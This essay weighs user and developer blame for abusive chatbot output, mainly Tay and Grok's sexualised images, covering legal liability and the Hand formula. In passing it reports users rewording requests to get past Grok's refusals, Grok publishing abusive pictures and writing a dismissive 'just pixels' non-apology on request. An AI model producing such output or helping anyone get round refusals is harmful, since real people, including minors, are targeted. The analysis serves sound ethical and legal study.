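Blaming users more for a chatbot scandal does not require blaming the company less, though people often argue as if it did. Suppose a burglar robs a warehouse while the night guard is asleep. The burglar is no less guilty because the guard slept, and the guard cannot excuse himself by describing how wicked the burglar was, since he was hired to stop burglars. If the police then discover that the burglar had been planning the theft for months, we think worse of the burglar but no better of the guard.

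The same is true of Colin and the developer. How much each is to blame depends on what each did, knew and could have done differently. Even if Colin had hated Joan for years, we still wouldn't know whether the developer had taken enough care.

Some facts affect both the user's responsibility and the developer's. If Colin had spent a weekend hunting for an obscure flaw in the model, he would seem more to blame and the developer less. But the developer would seem less to blame because the flaw was hard to find. The developer would be just as excusable if an innocent customer had stumbled on the same flaw, even though nobody else would be to blame.

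Compensation differs from blame because the total owed is fixed. Joan lost two days' wages, and once she has been repaid, nobody owes her anything more for them. A court that divides compensation between several defendants therefore needs percentages that add up to 100. Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100, though it is easy to assume they do.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing, where large teams write software and combine it with parts that others have written. She also warned that people might use the computer itself as a scapegoat.

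Chatbots that learn from the public, or reuse its words, fit this description fairly well. Scherer pointed out that a chatbot might learn to be offensive from thousands of small remarks by many people, some of whom might not have meant to teach it anything bad. It could be unfair to hold any one of them legally responsible. It would be equally unfair to blame a woman if Luda reused her old text message to a friend as an insult. But in both cases one company collected the contributions and decided what to do with them. For this reason, Scherer expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

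A plain request to Grok involves far fewer people outside the company. The user's account, the request and the picture all appear in the same public thread, so it is fairly clear who asked for what. The many people who contributed to the output work inside xAI, out of public view.

This makes it difficult to blame a particular engineer, but xAI can still explain what happened, fix it and pay for it as a company. It can also keep records that show which employee did what.

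### The responsibility gap

According to *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the operators of a learning machine cannot be responsible for what it does if they cannot predict it. He also argued that people lose control over more of machines' behaviour as machines become more complex and autonomous. If the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is, and Matthias calls this a "responsibility gap".

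A chatbot's output leaves a real gap in responsibility only if it is of a kind that no careful developer had reason to expect. Tay's remark about Gervais looks like a good example of a gap, because the user did not ask for it and apparently nobody at Microsoft wrote it. Microsoft could not have predicted that sentence, but the owner of a bad-tempered dog cannot predict which postman it will bite either. We still blame the owner for leaving the gate open, because the owner knew what sort of thing might happen. After Tay, it is hard to claim that a careful developer has no reason to expect racist insults.

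The gap is also narrower than its name suggests. Even if nobody were to blame for an abusive reply, the company could still explain it, prevent the next one and compensate the target. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues similarly think that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for its behaviour, but that only Microsoft must account for it. They add that users should answer for their own messages and not for Tay's. That seems too lenient towards people who played the repeating game, since their messages and Tay's contained the same words.

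### Can the chatbot take the blame?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, argues that chatbots should never be responsible for what they do. Bryson calls anything that changes its surroundings an agent, even a chemical. Very few agents are moral agents, which are responsible for the changes they make. She accepts that people could set up a legal or moral system that treated an AI as a moral agent. She thinks this would be a mistake, because leaving responsibility with people and companies is better for society and for any future AI that might suffer from its unequal relationship with its makers. Her position is therefore partly a recommendation about how to treat chatbots and partly a view about what they are.

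The idea that a chatbot could itself be responsible was easier to dismiss in Tay's day. Today's chatbots decline some requests and explain why, so they at least appear to understand the relevant considerations and act on them. If a chatbot could also answer for its past conduct, it would have something like the ability Gardner calls basic responsibility.

On 28 December 2025 Grok posted a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old. On 1 January its account seemed to apologise, posting a note signed "Sincerely, Grok" that expressed deep regret and described "a failure in safeguards". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". When someone asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and suggested that anyone who was upset should log off. Other users had it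 rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*.

Someone who would sign either letter on request has not apologised by signing the first one. The episode does not prove that no chatbot could ever answer for itself, because a hired speechwriter could also write both letters, and speechwriters are responsible for what they do. But readers could learn from Grok's note only what an apology would sound like, not whether anyone at xAI was sorry.

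Grok also could not follow its apology with the usual remedies, because it had no money to compensate the girls and no authority to change its own safeguards. According to the note, xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues", but Techdirt found no evidence that the company was changing anything. The following Tuesday, WIRED counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimwear or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

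The headline of NewsNation's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* presented Grok's note as a real apology, although the article mentioned that a user had asked for it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* left out the request but quoted unimpressed X users, one of whom asked whether the apology should come from Musk instead. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* complained that such headlines let the people who had made the decisions escape responsibility, while xAI refused to engage with reporters. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought that the company had admitted fault.

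### Whom the press and the public blame

Some news stories about Microsoft's chatbot Tay treated it as a person. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues analysed 56 stories in Spanish and English, and found that 40% held Twitter users responsible and 17% held Microsoft responsible. A third described an organised attack. A third also portrayed Tay as a human being or "baby robot" that users had harmed, while only 12% portrayed women or the ethnic and religious groups it had insulted as the victims. This coverage favoured Microsoft. However, the researchers collected stories from April to November 2016, so they may have missed much of the first week's coverage, and many of the outlets were Spanish.

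Experiments on public opinion give the developer a larger role. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read stories in which an AI hacked bank accounts, and to score each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the bank, the user's average score was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the user had only asked it to make money quickly and the AI had chosen hacking by itself, the user's score was 50 and the AI's was 74. The stories are about theft, but the difference between them is much like the difference between a user who plainly asks a chatbot for abuse and one who gets it by accident.

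Another group of about 80 people read the story of the malicious user with a developer added. The developer had found in testing that the AI could help attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat its competitors. The user now scored 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. These scores add up to 215, and the user's is no lower than before, so people did not treat blame as a fixed amount when they were free to choose.

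They were easier on the user who had only asked for money. The user's score fell from 50 to about 36 when the story included a developer that had skipped proper safety tests. This version also said the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised the score, if anything. A careless developer seems to make people more forgiving of a careless user, but not of a malicious one.

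People also differ on who should put things right. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants often felt AI companies were the most responsible for dealing with the harms, and one explained, "They built it." Others thought users had to learn what the technology could not do. People who role-play with chatbots on Character.AI also disagree about whom to hold responsible for the replies, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026).

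Blaming the chatbot is common too. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about manipulative chatbots. For one whose reasoning was opaque, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and only 2 the user. One participant thought that a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area". How people picture the machine probably matters. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a set of experiments on harmful decisions by AI, suggests that people blame an AI less if they see it as bound by its programming.

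Blame that people assign to a chatbot can shift to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. Each juror judged two cases and divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

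When jurors removed the AI from judgments that had blamed it, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user in 73% of cases. Much of this is arithmetic, because a juror who removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion raises all of them. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or user in 27% of the judgments. One juror had first given the victim 10%, the company that deployed the AI 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, this juror raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and lowered the company to 30%.

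None of these cases involved abusive output, but in one, a fraudster cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos. The women whose photographs Grok altered had often posted them on X themselves. Someone who first blames Grok, and then learns that a program cannot be at fault, might decide that the women should not have posted the photographs.

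## Arguments for holding the user or the developer responsible

In January 2026, an X user called DogeDesigner defended Grok by comparing it to a pen. "A pen doesn't decide what gets written," the user argued in a post that Ars Technica quoted, because the person holding it does. Musk replied to the post with his warning to people who made illegal content. Critics of xAI answer that the company could foresee the trouble and could have stopped it. Both arguments are respectable, and writing out their steps makes them easier to judge. Here, "responsible" means "to blame".

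### The case against the user

1. Whoever intends a wrong and starts it is responsible for it.
2. The user intended the abusive output and started it.
3. The chatbot is a neutral tool.
4. Therefore the user alone is responsible.

Few people would dispute the opening principle, that someone who gets another person to do harm is to blame for it. A man who pays a teenager to throw a brick through a neighbour's window is to blame for the damage, even though he didn't throw the brick himself. The teenager is also to blame, so the principle doesn't rule out that others are responsible too.

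Whether the user intended and started the abuse depends on the case. Someone who tells Grok to put a stranger in a bikini does both. The person who asked Tay whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist started the exchange but intended only small talk. The machine-learning blogger Smerity argued that many of Tay's worst tweets came from abusive text that was already in its training data before the launch. If so, an innocent question could have led Tay to repeat an insult that a stranger had written years earlier.

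Musk wrote that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and makes them only when users ask, according to Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it*. That is a fair point, but users may not have intended everything in the pictures they get, because some systems rewrite a request before generating anything and never show the user the new version. Jess Asato, a British MP who is suing xAI over sexualised images of her, says the company admits that it added graphic details to users' requests, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). If Asato is right, a user could ask for one humiliating picture and get a worse one with details that xAI added, and on X the user could not check it before Grok published it.

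### Is a chatbot a neutral tool?

xAI has used this defence in court. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, and described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", Tech Brew reported.

Calling Grok "neutral" clears its maker only if the word means that the tool adds nothing to the wrong beyond carrying out what the user has already worked out. The word might mean only that Grok has no wishes of its own about what it draws. In that case the maker can still be responsible, just as the owner of a loaded gun is responsible for leaving it on a nursery table, even though the gun has no wishes.

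A pen is neutral in the stronger sense that it adds nothing to what its user writes, so anyone using one to write a cruel poem about a colleague has to think of the poem himself. With a chatbot, he types the colleague's name and a line of instructions, and the developer's product supplies the rhymes, the comparisons and quite possibly the most cruel idea in the poem.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, describes how developers shape a chatbot's output. They choose the training data (OpenAI, for example, removed pornography from the data for its image generator DALL-E), write the system prompt, may rewrite requests, and decide what happens to an image after the model makes it. Grok's public system prompt included an instruction that the words "teenage" and "girl" in an image request did not necessarily mean a minor. Salvaggio suspects that this made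 Grok more likely to disregard its own warnings about children. He doesn't test this, but the question arises only because a chatbot, unlike a pen, comes with instructions from its developer.

Photoshop is a better comparison because it can also produce a fake picture of a real woman. After the Tay affair, the AI developer Alex Champandard wrote, "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" Bryson replied that this confuses a tool for making things with a thing that somebody has made. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building chatbots and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, Bryson would have condemned those customers but would still have been willing to discuss rules for the kit. But Tay was a single chatbot that Microsoft had made and encouraged the public to talk to.

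Grok's image feature falls somewhere between the two. It makes a different picture for every user, as Photoshop does, but it requires no skill. Adobe has never delivered a customer's forgery to the victim, whereas Grok published its pictures on X, and a woman got a notification for each one posted in reply to her. Lawfare counts each notification as a new instance of harassment.

xAI's own account of Harwood's behaviour also fits badly with the pen. The company says that Grok refused his requests because they broke its rules, and that he kept altering them to get round the refusals, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*. Pens do not refuse. A company that can make its product turn down some requests has a say in which others it accepts. This doesn't penalise xAI for having installed safeguards, because a developer that had never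 trained its model to refuse anything would have had the same choice and made it differently.

People who sell ordinary tools can be to blame for what customers do with them. A hardware shop may sell rope to anyone, but not to a man who says whom he plans to tie up with it. Plain requests to a chatbot often reveal the intended harm in the same way, as the Reuters reporters' requests to Grok did. No xAI employee was reading those requests, but a shop owner who replaced his assistants with a machine that sold rope regardless of what customers typed could hardly avoid blame on the grounds that no employee knew their plans.

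The defence works for some uses. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling of an insulting letter has written the insult himself, and if the exchange stays private, the developer has contributed almost nothing. The defence would also apply to the posts users dictated to Tay if Microsoft's account had not published them.

### Why "alone" does not follow

Even if chatbots were as neutral as pens, the user would not be the only person to blame if someone else had also done something wrong. As with the burglar and the sleeping guard, showing that one party is to blame does not settle whether the other is.

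People who want to keep the word "alone" can add the principle that when one person freely and deliberately does wrong, those whose earlier carelessness made it possible are not to blame. This principle has some merit. If a man leaves a ladder in his garden and a burglar climbs it to a neighbour's window, most of us would blame only the burglar. We would think differently if the man were a caretaker whose job included locking the ladder away, and burglars had already used it twice that month. The burglar chooses just as freely in both cases, so the difference is whether the man had a duty to guard against burglars.

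A user's free choice clears the developer of responsibility only if the developer had no duty to guard against that choice, and the claim that there was no such duty needs a separate argument.

### The case against the developer

1. The misuse was foreseeable.
2. Affordable safeguards against it existed.
3. The developer did not use them.
4. Therefore the developer is responsible.

These steps depend on the unstated premise that a company offering a product to the public has a duty to take reasonable care to protect other people from foreseeable harm, including harm from misuse. Car makers accept something like this when they fit door locks to guard against theft.

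Misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have expected it after making the enquiries the job calls for, even if nobody actually foresaw it. The developer need not predict the particular incident. But any product might foreseeably go wrong in some way, so it makes sense to describe the misuse in as much detail as the precaution requires. For example, a developer that expects some users to try for racist posts already knows enough to want a filter for racist language, because designing one does not require knowing who will type it or when.

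*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) makes the best-known case that Microsoft should have expected trouble with Tay. It discusses "learning software", which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Developers finish and test an ordinary program before releasing it, and some of them understand the code well enough to trace a fault. Learning software keeps changing after its release, so nobody understands it that well. Miller and colleagues conclude that developers of such software owe the public extra care, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Even if Microsoft's staff had not anticipated this particular attack, they should have expected that Tay might do something unforeseen.

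Miller and colleagues use a warning that by itself sounds close to "something might go wrong" to support precautions that work against surprises of any kind. They want developers to start with volunteers in a controlled setting, submit their plans to something like a university ethics board, be open about what they do not know, and allow longer for testing. A developer that can't predict what will go wrong has good reason to do all of this. It would be less fair to blame the developer on the same grounds for lacking a filter against one particular trick.

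Jeon Chang-bae, who chaired the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, made a similar argument about Luda. He told Lee Hyo-jin that because such systems can produce unpredictable results, Scatter Lab should have run enough simulations and trials before opening Luda to the public. Companies tend instead to cite this unpredictability as an excuse.

Miller and colleagues' argument may not strictly apply to Tay or to most later chatbots. Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after its launch, and most current chatbots do not change their weights while people talk to them. The reason behind the argument still applies, because nobody can read a model's weights and predict how it will answer a hostile stranger.

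Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) quotes Peter Lee as writing that Microsoft had planned "a lot of filtering", carried out user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that Microsoft knew harm was possible. That seems right, but Lee also said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. A company can test thoroughly for that without considering what a hostile user could do.

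### Whether affordable safeguards existed

Miller and colleagues regard human monitoring, at least for the first 24 hours, as the minimum Microsoft should have provided. They argue that it would have kept every offensive post from the public, and that the attackers, seeing no result, would probably have concluded that Tay was immune. Nine people, each taking five seconds per post, could have kept up with Tay's 100 posts a minute, and Microsoft could also have slowed Tay down. Either measure would have been a small burden compared with the embarrassment, although the monitors would have missed some posts whose meaning depended on the conversation.

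They also recommend the approach of Candid, a social media app whose software scored what people wrote and held back the worst. The software could learn about human conversation without posting anything publicly. This alternative is less convincing, since a company that wants a chatbot would still not have one after building a moderation system.

The evidence that safeguards were feasible is stronger for Grok. Rival chatbots refused the same plain requests in Reuters' tests. X already had software that marked some of Grok's pictures as unsuitable for viewing at work and made users click to see them. Salvaggio points out that X could have used the same software to block those pictures entirely. CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that by 14 January, two weeks after the trend took off, Grok seemed to have new limits on image generation. These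 emergency limits left many gaps, but if xAI could build them in two weeks under press scrutiny, it could presumably have built them before the launch.

The last factual step in the argument is that the developer failed to use the safeguards. The argument therefore does not count against a developer that used every affordable safeguard, even if a user still gets its chatbot to produce abuse.

### Hindsight and determined users

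People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Ashley St. Clair, a target of Grok's images who has sued xAI, told Fortune (2026) that the damage was "completely foreseeable". Her view is understandable, but hindsight may have influenced it, as it may have influenced anyone writing about Tay after March 2016.

The complaint that developers are judged in hindsight can be tested against what people wrote beforehand. Before the attack on Tay, Miller and colleagues had warned in 2008 that designers, buyers, trainers and anyone who releases an artificial agent share a duty to avoid harm from it, and that not knowing how it will behave does not excuse them. Researchers had also documented how readily people abuse chatbots. But Microsoft had run similar chatbots in China and Japan without much trouble, so the complaint has some force for Tay, though I would not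 call the attack unforeseeable. It has much less force for Scatter Lab, whose chief executive said he had expected the harassment, and almost none for xAI, because consumer groups had asked for an investigation of its image generator months before the pictures appeared on X.

Another objection is that no safeguard keeps everyone out, so nobody could offer a chatbot if developers had to stop every determined criminal. xAI described Harwood's conduct as "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). Musk also acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes do something unexpected.

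Critics of developers need only ask for affordable safeguards, not perfect ones. A front door with an ordinary lock is reasonably secure even though a locksmith can open it, so the developer's responsibility depends on whether the user needed similar skill to get past its safeguards. Harwood allegedly kept rewording his requests and opened several accounts under false names. Tech Brew notes that there is no evidence he hacked Grok, and contrasts him with the people Microsoft sued in 2024 for allegedly stealing the keys to an image generator. Developers can expect users to reword a request after a refusal, and they can count refusals and suspend the account. xAI evidently does some of this. According to Techdirt, the company says that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the US centre that handles child abuse material. False identities are harder to deal with, so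 the allegations about them, if true, count in xAI's favour.

Another lawsuit that Techdirt describes concerns a man accused of making more than 7,000 such images of his stepdaughter. The claimants allege that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. He may well have found another tool if Grok had refused, but if that excused xAI, it would excuse every developer. If the allegation is true, it also suggests that moderate safeguards deter some determined people, since this man apparently chose to avoid them.

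### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own computer and train away its refusals. The developer cannot suspend the user's account, because there is none, and cannot repair a copy it does not control. Blaming the developer for missing safeguards seems unfair when it supplied them and someone else removed them.

A person who removes a model's safeguards certainly takes on much of the blame. If he passes the altered model to others, he in effect becomes a developer, since he now decides how to safeguard it. But the original developer released the model knowing that people remove safeguards and that the release could not be undone. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications", according to a statement reproduced on Language Log,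 but released it later that year. Whether or not the initial caution was justified, OpenAI was treating misuse as a question to settle before publication.

A developer can therefore be blamed for how it released an open model, but not for failing to supervise each copy. It could have removed sexual images from the training data, which is harder to reverse than a trained refusal. It could also have paid someone to try to remove the safeguards and seen how long it took. Open models let researchers inspect a system for themselves and let small firms build on it without asking permission, and these benefits would be lost if developers withheld the models.

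The developer's responsibility also depends on the kind of abuse. Anyone can write a racist insult without a computer, so an open text model adds little to what a bigot can already do. Very few people could paint a convincing nude of a colleague, but an open image model lets many more people make one. Its developers therefore have more to consider before they publish it.

### The cost to other users, and the Hand formula

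Safeguards get in the way of people who mean no harm. A filter for slurs may block a novelist, a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda, or a woman who wants help reporting messages a man has sent her. Champandard thought that blaming the makers of chatbots for what people get them to say would surely halt progress in creative AI. Bryson answered that taking responsibility for one's creations does not meaningfully limit creativity. Aubrey Harris, in *Blame Everyone for Grok's Perverted Porn Problem*, notes that Google and OpenAI had restricted images that undress people and denies that such restrictions limit free speech.

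It is hard to think of a legitimate user who needs to generate images that undress a stranger without consent, so Bryson and Harris's argument is strong for such images. It would be harder to apply to insults, because filters have difficulty distinguishing satire, fiction and bad temper. How much a safeguard hinders other users has to be assessed separately for each one.

American lawyers have a well-known way of making this comparison. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner of a barge was at fault because nobody was aboard when it broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the harm it would do (L). The owner should take the precaution if

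B < P × L.

Suppose a company's photo-editing chatbot receives 2 million requests a month, and one in 10,000 leads to a sexualised picture of a real person who has not agreed to it. That makes 200 pictures a month. If the average harm to the person is £2,000, counting distress, lost work and the trouble of getting the picture removed, the expected harm is 20p per request (£2,000 ÷ 10,000), or £400,000 a month.

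The company could add an ordinary check that costs £60,000 a month to run and stops 80% of these pictures. It would also wrongly block 1% of all requests, or 20,000, and we can suppose each wrong block costs an innocent user £2 in time and annoyance. A strict check would cost the same to run and stop 95% of the pictures, but it would wrongly block 5% of requests.

| Monthly figures | No check | Ordinary check | Strict check |
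|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive pictures | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Harm to the people pictured | £400,000 | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| Running cost | £0 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Cost to users wrongly blocked | £0 | £40,000 | £200,000 |
| Total | £400,000 | £180,000 | £280,000 |

Neither check is perfect, so we have to compare each one's cost with the harm it prevents, not with all the harm. The ordinary check costs £100,000 and prevents £320,000 of harm, so the company ought to have it. Moving to the strict check would prevent another £60,000 of harm but cost users a further £160,000. Under Hand's test, the company may therefore stop at the ordinary check, and it is not at fault for the 40 pictures that still get through.

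The people in those 40 pictures might disagree, because the formula leaves out several things. It adds everybody's gains and losses together as if they belonged to one person. This mattered little in the barge case, where the precaution and much of the risk concerned the same owner's boat. Here the company and its customers benefit from the product, while the harm falls on people who may never have used it. The strict check would spare 30 of them a month but cause 80,000 minor annoyances, and it is not obvious that annoyances can be added together to outweigh that harm.

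The result also depends on the monetary value placed on humiliation, which somebody has to invent, and a company that does the calculation itself has an interest in choosing a low figure. If the average harm were valued at £6,000 instead of £2,000, the strict check would prevent an additional £180,000 of harm, and the company would then be obliged to use it. The obligation begins at an average of about £5,300.

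Some harms do not seem to belong in the calculation. Nobody would accept a developer weighing sexual images of children against its customers' convenience. Other harms are too spread out to be counted. Salvaggio worries that women may stop voicing opinions that could provoke hostile users into making sexual images of them, and the 200 does not include women who stay silent for this reason.

Finally, the formula does not account for the user's malice. A man who undresses a colleague enters the calculation as a probability, like the wind that moved the barge. That is reasonable for deciding what precautions to take, but it would be a mistake to use the figures to decide how much to blame him.

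### Six cases

The table applies both arguments to six invented cases. "User" means the person who typed the request, and the verdicts concern blame.

| Case | The user | The developer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user openly asks for a degrading picture of a colleague and gets it | To blame | Also to blame, if a cheap refusal was available | The picture took no effort to get |
| A user gets the picture after hundreds of disguised attempts | To blame, more clearly still | Little or no blame, unless it ignored the attempts | The effort needed, and how the developer responded to it |
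| A chatbot insults a student's religion when she asks for help with an essay | Not to blame | To blame, if reasonable testing would have found the fault | Nobody asked for the insult |
| A user strips the safeguards from an open model and makes the picture | To blame | To blame only for a careless release | What the developer could have known and done before publishing |
| A user makes the picture with a feature advertised as having no limits | To blame | To blame, with little room for excuses | The developer invited this kind of use |
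| A researcher obtains abusive replies to test for bias, and does not spread them | Not to blame | To blame for the fault, if it should have found it first | The researcher's purpose, and what happens to the replies |

In several of these cases, as with Colin's weekend of hunting for a flaw, the user's effort makes the user look worse and the developer look better. When a single plain sentence is enough to produce abusive output, the user may have acted on a moment's spite, and any tester who typed that sentence would have quickly found the problem.

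But the effort required drops once a user finds a way past the safeguards after 300 attempts and posts it on a forum, because the next person only has to copy it. The copier is still to blame for what he makes, and the person who posted the method is partly to blame for helping him. The developer had a good excuse for the first user's success, but loses it if it doesn't fix the gap after learning about the post.

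The student's case seems the simplest, but even there a developer could have an excuse. If one reply in a hundred million went wrong in this way, a careful company could test for months and miss it. It should still apologise to her and fix the fault. But if ordinary questions produce such insults every day, the company cannot have tested very carefully.

Developers have advertised their chatbots as permissive. Microsoft advertised Tay as having "zero chill", slang for being reckless (Future of Life Institute, 2016). Grok 3 had an "Unhinged Mode" whose replies xAI described as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", according to Fortune (2025). A company that describes its product this way can't also say that it did not foresee offensive replies, or that the product is neutral between polite and offensive ones.

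Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents three children whose photographs people altered with Grok, alleges that xAI marketed its "Spicy Mode" to attract users. But xAI's written terms forbid undressing real people. To apply the verdict in the table to xAI, one would have to show that the company gave users a different message through its marketing, including Musk's own jokes about bikinis. Even that would do little to excuse the user, because xAI may have led him to believe that it did not mind, but it could not have led him to believe that his colleague didn't mind.

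To be blameworthy, a user must intend the wrong or at least not care about it. Intending the output is not enough, because a researcher asks for abusive replies just as deliberately as someone who wants to hurt a person. The Reuters reporters had agreed to appear in one another's tests, so nobody became a target. A tester who used a stranger's photograph and left the result on X would have done to her exactly what the test was supposed to detect. Good testers also send their findings to the developer, which can then no longer complain that it is being judged in hindsight.

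## Who is liable in law

A man who uses a chatbot to make a colleague appear undressed in a photograph has wronged her, but whether he has broken the law depends on where he lives, how much of her body the picture shows and what he does with it. The developer's liability to her depends on different questions, such as whether a chatbot counts as a product. Courts have decided very little about Grok's images, and most of what the two sides say about them is still unproven.

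### Crimes that users can commit

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. The Act covers forgeries that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real photograph. When the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a child.

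"Intimate" roughly means that the picture shows a sexual act, uncovered genitals or a woman's bare nipples. Editing a picture to put a stranger in a bikini is therefore not a crime under this Act, even if it humiliates her. Making a nude picture of an adult and keeping it is not a crime under the Act either, because the crime is publishing it. The Act is hard to apply to Grok's public replies, because the user asks for the picture but xAI's account posts it. A prosecutor could argue that a user who tags Grok in a public thread is publishing through it, and a defence lawyer could answer that the user only asked for the picture.

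The Act also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such a picture after a valid request from the person in it. This duty became enforceable in May 2026. State attorneys general had already urged xAI to honour removal requests, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* from the D.C. Attorney General's Office.

British law applies at an earlier stage. As ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) noted, a law passed in 2025 made it illegal to create or request a deepfake of this kind without the consent of the adult it shows. A user who asks for one can therefore be guilty even if the chatbot refuses. The British definition of an intimate picture is also wider, because it includes people shown only in their underwear, although lawyers could dispute whether a bikini counts. The offence took effect in early February 2026, so it does not cover people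 who asked Grok for pictures in January. Prosecutors could still use an older offence against anyone who had shared an intimate fake.

Both countries treat cases involving children separately. In each, altering a photograph of a real child to make a sexual image is a serious crime, and so is possessing the result.

Before a user can be prosecuted, someone also has to find them. According to The Next Web, xAI says its reports to the US centre that handles child abuse material led to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. Some reports will concern the same person or someone abroad, so the ratio doesn't measure how many offenders escape, but a user weighing the risk may still conclude that arrest is unlikely.

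### Suing a user for breach of contract

xAI sued Terry Harwood in a Texas federal court in July 2026, accusing him of breaking its terms of service. The company wants damages and an order permanently barring him from its platform. To win, it must prove that he agreed to the terms and broke them. To recover more than a token sum, it must also prove that it lost something as a result. Harwood also faces criminal charges in South Carolina and had not publicly responded to the lawsuit when The Next Web reported it.

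xAI may find it hard to prove that a user agreed to its terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California, ruling in August 2026 on another user's privacy suit against xAI, found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. xAI was relying on a clause that sends disputes to Texas, but a user who never accepted the terms has not accepted the rules against abuse either. Harwood's position may be weaker than that user's, because xAI alleges that he opened several accounts and that Grok kept telling him he was breaking its rules.

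Contract law does very little for the people in the pictures. They are not parties to the agreement between xAI and its user, so they generally can't enforce it, and any damages would go to xAI.

### Section 230 and output that the company composes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually protects American platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a man makes a fake nude of a woman with software other than X's own and uploads it to X, she can sue him but generally not X.

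The protection does not cover information that the company itself is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part". Courts often ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing site was not protected for requiring users to state their sex and sexual orientation, but was protected for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

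xAI could argue that Grok is like the comments box, because the user supplies the photograph and the idea. This is difficult to accept for a plain request. A user who types eight words has not supplied the image of a woman's naked body, which is what makes the picture unlawful. If Grok also adds graphic details to users' requests, as the British MP Jess Asato says, the comparison gets worse. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, although judges need not follow what legislators say decades later.

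The comparison works much better for text that users dictated. When they dictated insults to Tay, they wrote every word, so Microsoft would have had a reasonable argument that the information came from the users. It could not have argued this about Tay's remark that Hitler invented atheism, which users had not dictated.

Judges have begun to consider who is liable in other settings. In a suit over fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms, a judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's own AI tools had materially contributed to the advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*). Shortly before that ruling, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. Their case could test the limits of Section 230, according to Miller (2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual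 images of minors could test limits*).

Even where Section 230 applies, it does not block federal criminal prosecutions or protect what a company says about its own product. Several of the suits against xAI concern such statements.

### Privacy and data protection

Jess Asato sued xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June 2026. She says users had Grok make pictures of her in a bikini and a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the case the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates.

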